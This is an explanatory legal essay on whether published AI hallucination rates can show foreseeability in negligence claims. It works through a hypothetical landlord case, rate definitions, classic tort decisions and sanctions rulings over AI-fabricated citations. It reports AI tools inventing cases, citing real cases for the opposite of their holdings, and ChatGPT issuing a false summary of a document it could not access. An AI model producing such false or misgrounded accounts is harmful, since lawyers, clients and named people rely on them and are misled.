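# Can Published Hallucination Rates Support Legal and Regulatory Findings of Foreseeability?

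## What is a hallucination rate, and what does foreseeability mean in law?

An AI hallucination is an output that states something false or cites a source that does not support its statement. A hallucination rate is the share of tested outputs that meet a stated definition of hallucination. Developers, vendors and academic researchers publish these rates for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) explains that a language model generates text by predicting how likely each word or character is, given the text around it. In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Someone harmed by a false output may offer a published hallucination rate as proof that the harm was foreseeable.

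Suppose a landlord's lawyer asks a legal research tool whether a landlord who served notice late can still recover unpaid rent. The tool answers yes and links to a real appeal court judgment, but the court held the opposite. The lawyer never opens the link, opposing counsel reads the relevant passage aloud at the hearing, and the landlord loses. The landlord sues both the lawyer and the company that sold the tool, and both reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake. The landlord then cites a result from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) on which tools of the same kind hallucinated in 20% of their answers.

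The tool in the example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it first fetches documents from a database and then writes its answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe this as answering "open-book" and show that it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They asked Lexis+ AI, a RAG tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Lexis+ AI returned a real 2010 decision by a different judge.

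### Three widths of the word

In its narrowest sense, "hallucination" means an invented source, such as a case, article or web address that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) counts fabricated web addresses in citations, "regardless of whether the underlying claim is true". A program can check whether thousands of web addresses exist, but it can't check sentences about the law as reliably. A narrow definition can still produce high rates. The same paper cites earlier work on computer science references in which the hallucination rate for titles ranged from 47% for GPT-4 to 77% for Llama 2 7B, both now old models.

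A broader usage covers any false statement, with or without a source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of language model errors. In one of its examples, three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three answered, but none gave the correct title or year.

An even broader definition includes true statements whose cited sources do not support them. Magesh and colleagues call such statements misgrounded, and count a response as hallucinated if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. Their example is the correct statement that the U.S. Constitution protects same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination at least as broadly, as content that is "factually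 inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

The same output can therefore be a hallucination in one study and a success in another:

| Output | Counting invented sources | Counting false statements | Counting false statements and unsupportive sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule, nonexistent case | Yes | Only if the citation itself counts as a statement | Yes |
| Real case, cited for the opposite of its holding | No | Yes | Yes |
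| True rule, real but irrelevant case | No | No | Yes |

The landlord's answer belongs in the middle row. A vendor could truthfully report that its tool had never invented a case, even though the landlord lost a claim because of the tool's answer. This is a practical problem because companies in this market use the word "hallucination" inconsistently. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive apparently used it only for fabricated cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it in a December 2023 press release to mean "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, in this sense, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of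 hallucinations. They also think a real citation that doesn't support the tool's answer is potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because the user has to open, read and understand the source to notice the mistake.

### The rate as a fraction

Whatever the definition, the rate is a fraction:

rate = tested units that contain a hallucination ÷ all tested units

A hallucination rate may be measured per claim, per sentence or per answer, and the choice changes the result a great deal. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with ten claims contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With thirty claims, it is about 45%. A vendor could correctly describe that system as 98% accurate, while a user could correctly complain that nearly half of its long answers contained an error.

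Independence is often a poor assumption. A model that has misread a judgment may make several false claims about it. If we don't know how errors cluster, a 2% error rate per claim implies only that between 2% and 20% of ten-claim answers contain an error. The figure is 2% if every answer is either all wrong or all right, and 20% if no answer contains more than one error.

The share of responses containing an error can differ widely from what the simple formula predicts. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports error rates by claim and by response for four models. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. That model averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, or about 7.5 claims in all, so independent errors at 4.5% would have affected roughly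 29% of responses, compared with the 4.8% reported. Part of the gap probably arises because the response rate counts only major errors. Clustering of errors and differences in response length may explain some of the rest, but the chart does not separate these effects. The improvement between models also depends on the unit, since o3's rate is nearly three times as high by claims and more than four and a half times as high by responses.

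A litigant could also choose between figures that one company published on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), published on December 11, 2025, reports that 93.9% of the new model's ChatGPT answers were free of errors with web search and 88.0% without it, which leaves errors in 6.1% and 12.0% of answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a hallucination rate under 1% with browsing in each of five subject areas, including "legal and regulatory". The sentence with that figure does not specify whether it is a share of claims or of answers. The two documents may be consistent, because OpenAI noted that error rates are far lower per claim than per response, since most responses contain many claims. Someone who cites "under 1%" in court as the chance that a legal answer contains a mistake may therefore be citing a rate per claim.

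What counts as an error can also change while the label stays the same. In the December 2025 card, OpenAI counted responses with at least one major factual error. By August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) counted responses with at least one factual error of any size, on prompts the company had chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) based its response-level rate on conversations that users had already flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI warned in both 2026 documents against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

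The denominator also needs to be defined carefully, because models sometimes decline to answer. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions with a single right answer. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, and o4-mini abstained on 1%. If a model is asked 100 questions, declines 50 and gets 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 10% of all the questions, or 20% of those it answered. The 20% figure is more relevant to the landlord, whose lawyer received an answer.

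Finally, a hallucination rate depends on who or what decides which outputs are wrong. OpenAI has used other language models as graders, and conceded in the GPT-5.2 announcement that these "may make errors themselves". Grading is harder in law because many legal questions have more than one defensible answer, and on those the rate partly reflects the grader's opinion. Mik quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who contrasted legal decisions, which often involve gray areas, with tennis line calls, which have a definite answer and which some tournaments now leave to cameras. The landlord's case is easier to grade than most, since anyone who reads the judgment can see which way it went.

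### Where foreseeability enters

Negligence is the branch of law under which people pay for harm caused by their carelessness. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), a plaintiff in a U.S. state court must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and an injury. Courts consider foreseeability when they examine duty, breach and proximate causation. The reasoning is that people cannot take precautions against a risk they don't know about.

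The judge first decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any duty of care. Most state courts treat foreseeability as relevant to that decision, often as the most important factor. Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped it from this stage because they consider it a factual question for the jury. The disagreement goes back at least to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), in which a railroad guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a distant bystander. Judge Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty because harm to someone in her position was not foreseeable. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that foreseeability matters only to how far liability should reach. In the invented case, the lawyer plainly owes the landlord a duty, but it is much less certain whether the vendor owes one to its customer's client.

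Breach is the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable risk. Juries usually decide it, weighing how likely and how severe the harm was against the precautions available. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. The jury has to judge by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

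Scope of liability, which American courts usually call proximate cause, limits which consequences of a breach the defendant must pay for. One common test is whether the injury "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A plaintiff who has proved a breach can still lose because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

Whether a published rate helps show foreseeability depends largely on how generally one describes the harm. Abungu observes that plaintiffs will frame the risk broadly, while defendants will focus on the particular chain of events. If the foreseeable risk is that a research tool will sometimes misstate a case, a published rate that counts misstated cases is almost direct evidence of it. Hardly any published rate could help if the risk has to be that this particular tool would state the opposite of a particular holding on late notice.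 The rule for breach favors the broader description. Many courts look more closely at the particular plaintiff and injury when they decide duty and proximate cause, so the same rate may be persuasive on breach but weak on those elements.

The landlord's claim is also harder because the loss was financial. Abungu's argument covers only personal injury, partly because tort law protects bodily integrity more strongly than purely financial interests. A court could accept that the vendor foresaw the error and still find that the vendor owed the landlord no duty.

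A plaintiff might instead treat the tool as a product and sue over its design or its warnings. Foreseeability plays a different structural role in those claims, as Abungu notes, but it still matters. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of products liability, an influential summary of the law, the question is roughly whether a reasonable alternative design or a reasonable warning would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks.

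### Four jobs for one number

Someone may use a published rate for any of four purposes in a dispute like the landlord's or in a regulator's investigation of the vendor. The rate must meet different requirements for each purpose.

- To show notice: that the vendor or the lawyer knew tools of this kind make such mistakes, or had access to information that should have told them.
- To size the risk: how often the mistakes happen, and so how much care was reasonable.
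- To show that a particular output was wrong, in this case the answer about late notice.
- To test whether an advertised figure was true, if the vendor sold the tool as 99% accurate or free of hallucinations.

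## How likely must an error be before the law calls it foreseeable?

Negligence law sets no percentage at which an error becomes foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of that general kind, and a very small chance can be enough. Probability matters more to the question of breach, when a judge or jury decides how much care the risk required.

The High Court of Australia kept these questions apart in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), a case about a water-skier who fell in shallow water near a sign reading "deep water". Justice Mason wrote that the court must first ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of injury to the plaintiff, or to a class of people that includes the plaintiff. If so, the court asks what that person would have done, given the size of the risk, its probability, and the expense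 and inconvenience of a precaution. Foreseeability alone is easy to prove under this approach because, according to lawlife's case note, Mason treated any risk that is "not far-fetched or fanciful" as foreseeable.

Almost any published hallucination rate would meet that standard. If a tool misstates the law in one answer out of 1,000 and answers thousands of questions a day, nobody could call the risk fanciful. Some lawyers think the standard is too weak for this sort of reason. A post in the ODG archive, an email discussion among academic lawyers, mentions frequent criticism of it as "undemanding", although a 4–2 majority of the High Court later declined to overrule *Shirt*. New South Wales has set a higher threshold in its Civil Liability Act 2002, which requires a risk that is "not insignificant". That change would matter for a tool that almost never errs, but it would hardly help the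 vendor of one that is wrong in one answer out of five.

### Six balls in 38 years

On August 9, 1947, a batsman at the Cheetham Cricket Club in England hit a ball out of the ground. It cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch, traveled nearly 100 yards and struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. She sued the club and lost in the House of Lords in *Bolton v Stone* (1951).

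The court's evidence of how often balls cleared the fence was not very good. Lord Porter thought that Stone had proved six balls in the road in 38 years. Two people who had been members for more than 30 years testified that balls very rarely cleared the fence during a match. A neighbor who lived closer to the ground remembered five or six balls hitting his house or landing in his yard in the last few years, but he was vague about the number.

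Stone argued that a single ball in the road would have been warning enough. Lord Porter accepted that the club knew a ball might leave the ground and that there was a "conceivable possibility" of its hitting someone, but he did not accept that this made the club negligent. If it did, he reasoned, nobody could safely fly an airplane or drive a car, since an accident is always possible. Negligence required a reasonable possibility both of the ball leaving the ground and of an injury following, with "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it".

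Lord Porter's wording treats probability as partly a matter of foreseeability, whereas Mason would have left it for the second question. On either approach, the club's record proved that it knew about the risk, but also helped it win because the numbers were so low. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the English High Court reaffirmed the decision in November 2020, after a lower court tried to distinguish it.

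A vendor with a very low hallucination rate would probably cite *Bolton*. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Lord Porter counted the balls hit out of the ground per year rather than per ball bowled, and six in 38 years is about one every six years. A tool that gives 10 million answers a year and errs in 0.001% of them produces 100 false answers a year. The vendor would do better to rely on the other half of Lord Porter's test, the likelihood of injury. Very few of the balls that left the ground hit anyone, and a lawyer will likewise notice or never use many of the false answers that a hallucination rate counts.

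### A small risk that cost nothing to avoid

A low probability is a weaker defense when the precaution is cheap. In the leading example, a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Welding on a nearby wharf set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships.

The wharf's owner sued first. H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 1*, from an open-access casebook, reports that the trial judge found the defendant could not reasonably be expected to know that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled for the defendant in 1961. An English Court of Appeal judgment of 1963, published by BAILII, explains the Privy Council's rule that a careless defendant pays only for the kinds of damage a reasonable person would have anticipated. The company therefore did not have to pay for the fire,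 even though its crew had been careless with the oil.

The owners of the two ships sued over the same fire, using different evidence. H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2* recounts that the trial judge found the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible only "in very exceptional circumstances", and rejected the claim. The Privy Council reversed him in 1966. Lord Reid wrote, in the extract in e-lawresources' *The Wagon Mound No.2*, that the ship's engineer ought to have known that such oil could burn on water, and "probably ought to have known that this had in fact happened before".

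In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, Lord Reid accepted that the risk was very small but held that a reasonable person would neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The engineer had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offense and a waste of money, and he could have stopped it at once. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid had thought it wrong to consider how difficult the remedy would be, but by 1966 he had made that difficulty central.

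The same fire was therefore unforeseeable in the first lawsuit and foreseeable in the second, because the second court had better evidence of what a ship's engineer should have known. A published hallucination rate can give a plaintiff similar evidence by showing that the same kind of error has happened before, and how often.

The cost of preventing an error may matter as much as its rate. A program can check whether a cited case exists, so a vendor that skips the check might be negligent even if its tool invents only one case in every 1,000 answers. At the same rate, the vendor might not be negligent for errors that are harder to catch automatically, including the landlord's.

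### Putting numbers into the Hand formula

American lawyers often express this trade-off with a formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee responsible for it had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help from two nearby tugs, which could have kept the barge afloat.

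Judge Learned Hand reviewed about a century of cases on absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there could be none, because the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if:

B < P × L

Hand applied his formula without numbers. He considered the short January days, the wartime traffic and the tugs constantly moving barges in and out, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He left open whether the same was true at night, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

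A hallucination rate seems to provide the sort of number Hand lacked. Suppose the landlord's law firm gets 1,000 answers a year from its research tool, 2% of the false answers cause a client a loss, and the average loss is $5,000. If the tool hallucinates in 17% of its answers, the expected loss is:

1,000 × 0.17 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $17,000 a year

If it hallucinates in 0.001% of its answers, the expected loss is:

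1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $1 a year

Suppose the firm could pay someone $100 an hour to read the cited passage behind every answer, at five minutes each. That would cost about $8,300 a year. At the 17% rate, the firm should pay for the check if it would prevent at least half of the expected loss. At the 0.001% rate, the formula wouldn't justify even one minute of checking a year. If the check caught every error, it would pay for itself at any hallucination rate above about 8.3%, though that threshold applies only to this firm and this precaution.

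The hallucination rate is only one of the inputs. We also need to know how many answers the firm uses, what share of the false ones cause a loss, how large the losses are, what a precaution costs and how many errors it would prevent. The vendor's usage logs may show how many answers the firm uses, and accountants can estimate the cost of checking. The share of false answers that cause a loss is much harder to find, because it depends on whether the lawyer opens the link, whether opposing counsel notices the mistake and whether the point matters to the case. A benchmark can't measure any of this because it ends when the grader marks the answer.

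Changing that one assumption changes the result as much as changing the hallucination rate does:

| False answers that cause a loss | Expected yearly loss at a 17% rate | Expected yearly loss at a 0.001% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1,700 | $0.10 |
| 2% | $17,000 | $1 |
| 20% | $170,000 | $10 |

In the top row, reading every passage would cost the firm almost five times the loss it could prevent, even though the tool is wrong 17% of the time.

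The same gap between a dangerous event and an injury appeared in the High Court of Australia's *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007). A 14-year-old boy dived from a bridge, struck the bed of the estuary and became partially paraplegic. Young people had jumped and dived from the bridge for many years, but nobody had reported an injury before his. The boy won at trial and in the first appeal, then lost in the High Court. Justice Gummow wrote that a court must identify the relevant risk correctly and judge the precautions without hindsight. The history of frequent diving was good evidence that the authority should have expected more diving, but much weaker evidence of how often a dive would injure someone.

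Unlike the law firm, the vendor can fix an error once for all of its customers. If it serves 10,000 firms like this one, the total expected loss is $170 million a year at the 17% rate and $10,000 at the 0.001% rate. A $5,000 improvement that removed most of the errors would be worth making at either rate, but at the lower rate no single firm would have reason to pay for it.

A vendor might also answer that its rate is no worse than its competitors'. That is relevant, but Abungu notes that many courts have found that an industry's customs fell short of the required care. Hand cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner's owners liable for leaving nobody aboard, even though this was the custom in that harbor. He also suggested that custom might decide whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, so an industry average may carry some weight when the law has no settled view of what is reasonable.

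### "AI tools state falsehoods" or "nobody could foresee this falsehood"

Before a court weighs any of these numbers, the parties will argue about which risk they measure. The landlord will describe the risk as "AI tools state falsehoods", and the vendor will reply that nobody could foresee this particular falsehood about late notice. If the law required foresight that specific, nearly every negligence claim would fail. Lord Porter did not ask whether the club could have predicted the particular shot hit that afternoon in 1947, which nobody could have done.

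AI developers have a more sophisticated version of the argument, which Abungu attributes to the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, among others. It holds that AI models find patterns no human can visualize and arrive at solutions no human would think of, so if their own builders can't foresee what they will do, it is hard to see how a reasonable person could. This has some force when an AI system does something nobody has seen before, but much less when it hallucinates. A developer may be unable to predict which answers will be false and still know fairly well how many will be, just as an insurer can't predict which houses will burn but can estimate how many will.

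Legal scholars disagree less about the right approach than about how much courts need to change the law to adopt it. Abungu reports that Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues think it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable in AI cases. Gabriel Weil proposes that, when assessing proximate cause, courts hold developers liable if the developers could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

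In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI mostly fits existing tort law and that courts need only targeted refinements. Medical malpractice law, for instance, already deals with uncertainty about whether a treatment changed a patient's outcome. Abungu reads Herbosch as accepting liability if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

Abungu wants the main change to come earlier, when the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. Most state courts that consider foreseeability at that stage look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, and only a handful consistently ask about the general range of harm. Under Abungu's proposal, judges would treat physical injury by autonomous AI agents, whether through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, as a foreseeable category of harm. Abungu argues that developers chose accuracy and efficiency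 over predictability, so it would be unfair to let them escape liability because their agents are unpredictable.

One objection is that a broad enough category makes everything foreseeable. Everyone knows that software fails, so "AI may cause harm" would cover any loss, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Critics make much the same complaint about "far-fetched or fanciful". Abungu replies that breach and proximate cause would still limit liability, and that both should stay fact-intensive. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer took too little care, and the developer could still show that the specific injury was unforeseeable.

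That reply answers the objection in principle, but adopting it would make lawsuits more expensive for defendants. Judges would dismiss fewer cases for lack of duty before trial, and many defendants would settle rather than face a jury.

Abungu's proposal also wouldn't cover the landlord as it stands. It is limited to personal injury and concerns agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, whereas the landlord's lawyer chose to rely on an answer. The argument about design choices is easier to apply here. For example, a vendor decides how readily its tool declines to answer, and a tool that declines more often may make fewer mistakes.

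Published studies may also narrow the dispute by describing the risk at a level between the two extremes. If a study separately counts real cases cited for the opposite of their holdings, the vendor would find it harder to argue that this description is too general.

### What "can make mistakes" does

A plaintiff can also claim that the vendor failed to warn. In American product liability law, the duty to warn commonly covers risks that were known or knowable when the manufacturer sold the product. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California tied "knowable" to the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A hallucination rate published before the sale would be part of that knowledge, even if nobody at the company had read it. A rate published afterward is weaker evidence, though a plaintiff could argue that the vendor could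 have run the same test earlier.

A vendor has more room to defend itself against a negligence claim over a missing warning. The test is what a reasonably careful manufacturer would have known and done, so the vendor can argue that such a manufacturer would have thought the risk too small to mention.

Many AI products carry a warning such as "can make mistakes". The warning may discharge the duty to warn, and it can weaken a claim that someone reasonably relied on the output, as OpenAI's warnings did in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*. It also makes it hard for the company to deny knowing about the risk. *Dederer* illustrates both effects. The lower courts inferred, partly from the "no diving" signs on the bridge, that the roads authority knew people dived there. But the boy admitted that he had seen and understood the signs, and the authority won in the end. Gummow wrote that a duty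 of care requires reasonable care and does not require a defendant to prevent potentially harmful conduct.

The concession does most vendors little harm, since published rates already make it hard for them to deny notice. Whether the warning was adequate is a more serious question. "Can make mistakes" is equally true of a tool that errs in 17% of its answers and one that errs in 0.001%, and it doesn't tell a lawyer what to look for. A warning that the tool sometimes cites real cases for the opposite of what they held would give the lawyer a reason to open the link to the case. If the vendor knew of a high rate of such errors, a jury could reasonably find the generic warning inadequate.

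Even a good warning may not protect the vendor from liability. The American Law Institute's restatement does not treat warnings as a substitute for a reasonably safe design, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not let companies use contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. The landlord also never saw the tool's screen. In prescription drug cases, many American courts allow a manufacturer to meet its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient, and the vendor would argue that the lawyer's role is like the doctor's. But the warning told the lawyer only what lawyers already knew, which weakens that argument.

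## How have courts used evidence of hallucination so far?

Judges have mostly encountered AI hallucinations in briefs that lawyers filed without checking. The judge then decides whether to punish the lawyer for failing in a duty to the court. Nobody has to prove an injury, and the company that made the tool is not a party. A smaller group of decisions applies the ordinary law of negligence or defamation to companies that built or deployed a chatbot. None of the best-known cases in either group was decided on the basis of a measured hallucination rate.

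### A well-known risk without a number

In Marla Martin's bankruptcy case, *In re Martin* (2025), Judge Michael Slade of the federal bankruptcy court in northern Illinois found that the lawyer Thomas Nield and his firm had filed a brief with fake quotations and nonexistent authority, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Any Lawyer Unaware That [Generative AI Research] Is Playing with Fire* (2025). A later bankruptcy ruling, *In re Troylond USA* (2026), adds that Nield cited four cases for one legal proposition, that none of them existed as he described, and that no court had written the words he quoted.

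Nield objected that an earlier court had called the risk of fake citations well known without citing any study. Slade rejected the objection, writing that any lawyer who didn't know that using generative AI for legal research "is playing with fire is living in a cloud". He pointed to judicial reports, press coverage, earlier opinions and training courses for lawyers, but cited no hallucination rate. He ordered Nield and the firm to pay $5,500 and required Nield and a senior colleague to attend a course.

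A study of hallucination rates would not have answered Nield's objection, because the dispute was about whether lawyers knew that AI tools invent cases, not how often the tools do so. Lawyers could be unaware of a tool that invents cases in 30% of its answers, yet know about one that does so in one answer out of 10,000 because of a few embarrassing hearings. News stories and training courses are better evidence of what a profession knows.

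In April 2026, after the lawyer in *Troylond* admitted filing pleadings with false cases, the bankruptcy court chose a sanction without discussing foreseeability.

### Where "30-50%" came from

One appellate court, the California Court of Appeal, did quote a hallucination rate, in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Sylvia Noland had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions, and lost. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed with an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, but many had nothing to do with the topics he cited them for. A study that counted only nonexistent cases would have missed most of the brief's errors.

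Mostafavi said that he wrote the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He admitted relying on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them.

The court remarked that the problem might be getting worse. It quoted a May 2025 Forbes article that said OpenAI's newest models hallucinated "30-50% of the time, according to company tests". Those tests were almost certainly the ones in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), published three weeks before the article. On PersonQA, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. On SimpleQA, the other test in that part of the document, the rates were 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini, which are outside the article's range.

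PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. OpenAI described both tests as evaluations that "aim to elicit hallucinations", so neither estimates how often a model errs in ordinary use. Few outsiders could have examined PersonQA more closely. In a blog post on the day he read the card, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines (Willison, 2025).

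The apparent doubling from o1 to o3 also depends on how one treats unanswered questions. For each model, OpenAI reported the share of PersonQA questions answered correctly and the share hallucinated, and these do not add up to 100%. If the remainder consists of questions the model did not answer, we can work out how often each model was wrong when it did answer:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder | Hallucinated, as a share of questions answered |
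|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

On this reading, o3 was still worse than o1, but by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 2. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones. It added that the cause needed more research.

We can learn little from this about Mostafavi's brief. OpenAI had tested short factual answers about people, while the court was examining quotations from judgments in a long legal document. The test covered particular OpenAI models, but Mostafavi had used products from four companies, and each product has run on many different models. OpenAI had also released GPT-5, a newer model than those in the article, the month before the ruling.

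In the brief, 91% of the quotations were fabricated, but that isn't a usable estimate of ChatGPT's error rate either. The court published its opinion because the brief was so unusual. Briefs in which the AI made no mistakes, or in which a lawyer caught the mistakes, don't lead to published opinions.

### Why the number didn't matter

The court based the sanction on what it called a fundamental duty of attorneys to read the authorities they cite and confirm that those authorities support the argument, so the outcome did not depend on the Forbes figure. Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could invent legal authority. The court believed him but still ordered him to pay $10,000.

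The court also thought he should have known. Newspapers had covered fake citations since 2023, other courts had written about them repeatedly, and in November 2023 the State Bar of California had told lawyers to "critically review, validate, and correct" AI output. The court concluded that "even a superficial review of the literature" would have warned him. This is the kind of evidence Slade used, and it would have been enough to establish notice without the percentage.

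The rule in *Noland* requires a lawyer to read the cases however rarely the tool errs, whereas the Hand formula can excuse a lawyer from checking a very reliable tool. A court hearing the landlord's malpractice claim could treat the *Noland* rule as good evidence of what a reasonable lawyer does. The lawyer who never opened the link would then have trouble defending that omission at any hallucination rate.

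The landlord would still have to prove that the carelessness caused a loss, a question judges can ignore in sanctions cases. The court in *Noland* considered the appeal on its merits and found Noland's arguments "wholly without merit", so she would struggle to show that she lost because of the fake quotations. The landlord's lawyer could make a similar argument, because the judgment behind the link went against the landlord's position. The landlord would need to show that correct research would have produced a better argument, a settlement or at least a smaller legal bill.

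Using a specialist AI tool does not reduce a lawyer's duty. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found false quotations and misleading legal arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal research service Westlaw. The lawyer had cited real cases but relied on staff to supervise the AI's work. The court held that the existence of the cases did "not absolve him", and that a lawyer's duties of competence and candor apply "no matter the tools attorneys use". LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning at length.

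*Farris* is the closest of these cases to the landlord's, since both involve a research product for lawyers that misrepresented real law. Evidence that CoCounsel errs less often than ChatGPT probably would not have helped Howe. He could not have taken the figure from the Stanford audit by Magesh and colleagues because, as LLRX notes, that audit was finished before this version of CoCounsel came out.

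### What the sanctions cases can prove against a vendor

These rulings do not decide whether a vendor is liable, but a plaintiff could use them as evidence of what the vendor knew. A company that sells research software to lawyers would have to explain how it missed them. The State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials* include a 2026 article by Judge Scott Schlegel with the title *Nearly One Thousand Cases Later, Is It Time for Mandatory AI Literacy?*

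Hundreds of the cases also show lawyers using false answers without checking them, information that benchmarks don't provide. In *Noland*, the opposing side apparently didn't notice the fabrications until the court raised them, so opposing counsel can't be relied on to catch them either. These cases make it harder for the landlord's vendor to argue that it could not have expected a lawyer to leave the link unopened.

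A count of cases involving false citations doesn't give us a rate. We would also need to know how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and how many false citations nobody caught. A thousand cases could be a tiny share of AI-assisted filings or a fairly large one.

The vendor could use the same rulings against the lawyer. The court in *Noland* quoted a federal judge's view that fake citations are "entirely preventable by competent counsel". The vendor would argue that a competent lawyer was the expected safeguard and that the lawyer's failure caused the loss.

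### Is a developer at fault because it knows its model makes mistakes?

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the main decision on this question. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the defendant was Mark Walters, a radio host accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

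OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes two conversations that day. In the first, Riehl pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. In the second, he provided only a web address. The ChatGPT model he was using had no internet access. It first replied that it could not open the document, but later produced the false summary. Riehl and Walters afterward tried to recreate the error, and OpenAI found no evidence that it ever happened again.

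The risk of error changed greatly within a day, even though the user, model and document were the same. A single hallucination rate for the model would have applied to both conversations. A rate for summaries of documents the model cannot open would have been much more relevant, and presumably much higher.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, deciding the case without a trial. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) explains that she gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own: the output was not defamatory in context, Walters had not shown fault, and he had not shown that he could recover damages.

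Cason's reasoning on fault is the part of her ruling most relevant to hallucination rates. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes it at length. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that he had cited no case holding a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She reasoned that such a rule would impose strict liability, meaning liability even without carelessness, and that a developer could not run a language model at all, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". She also noted that Walters had offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them.

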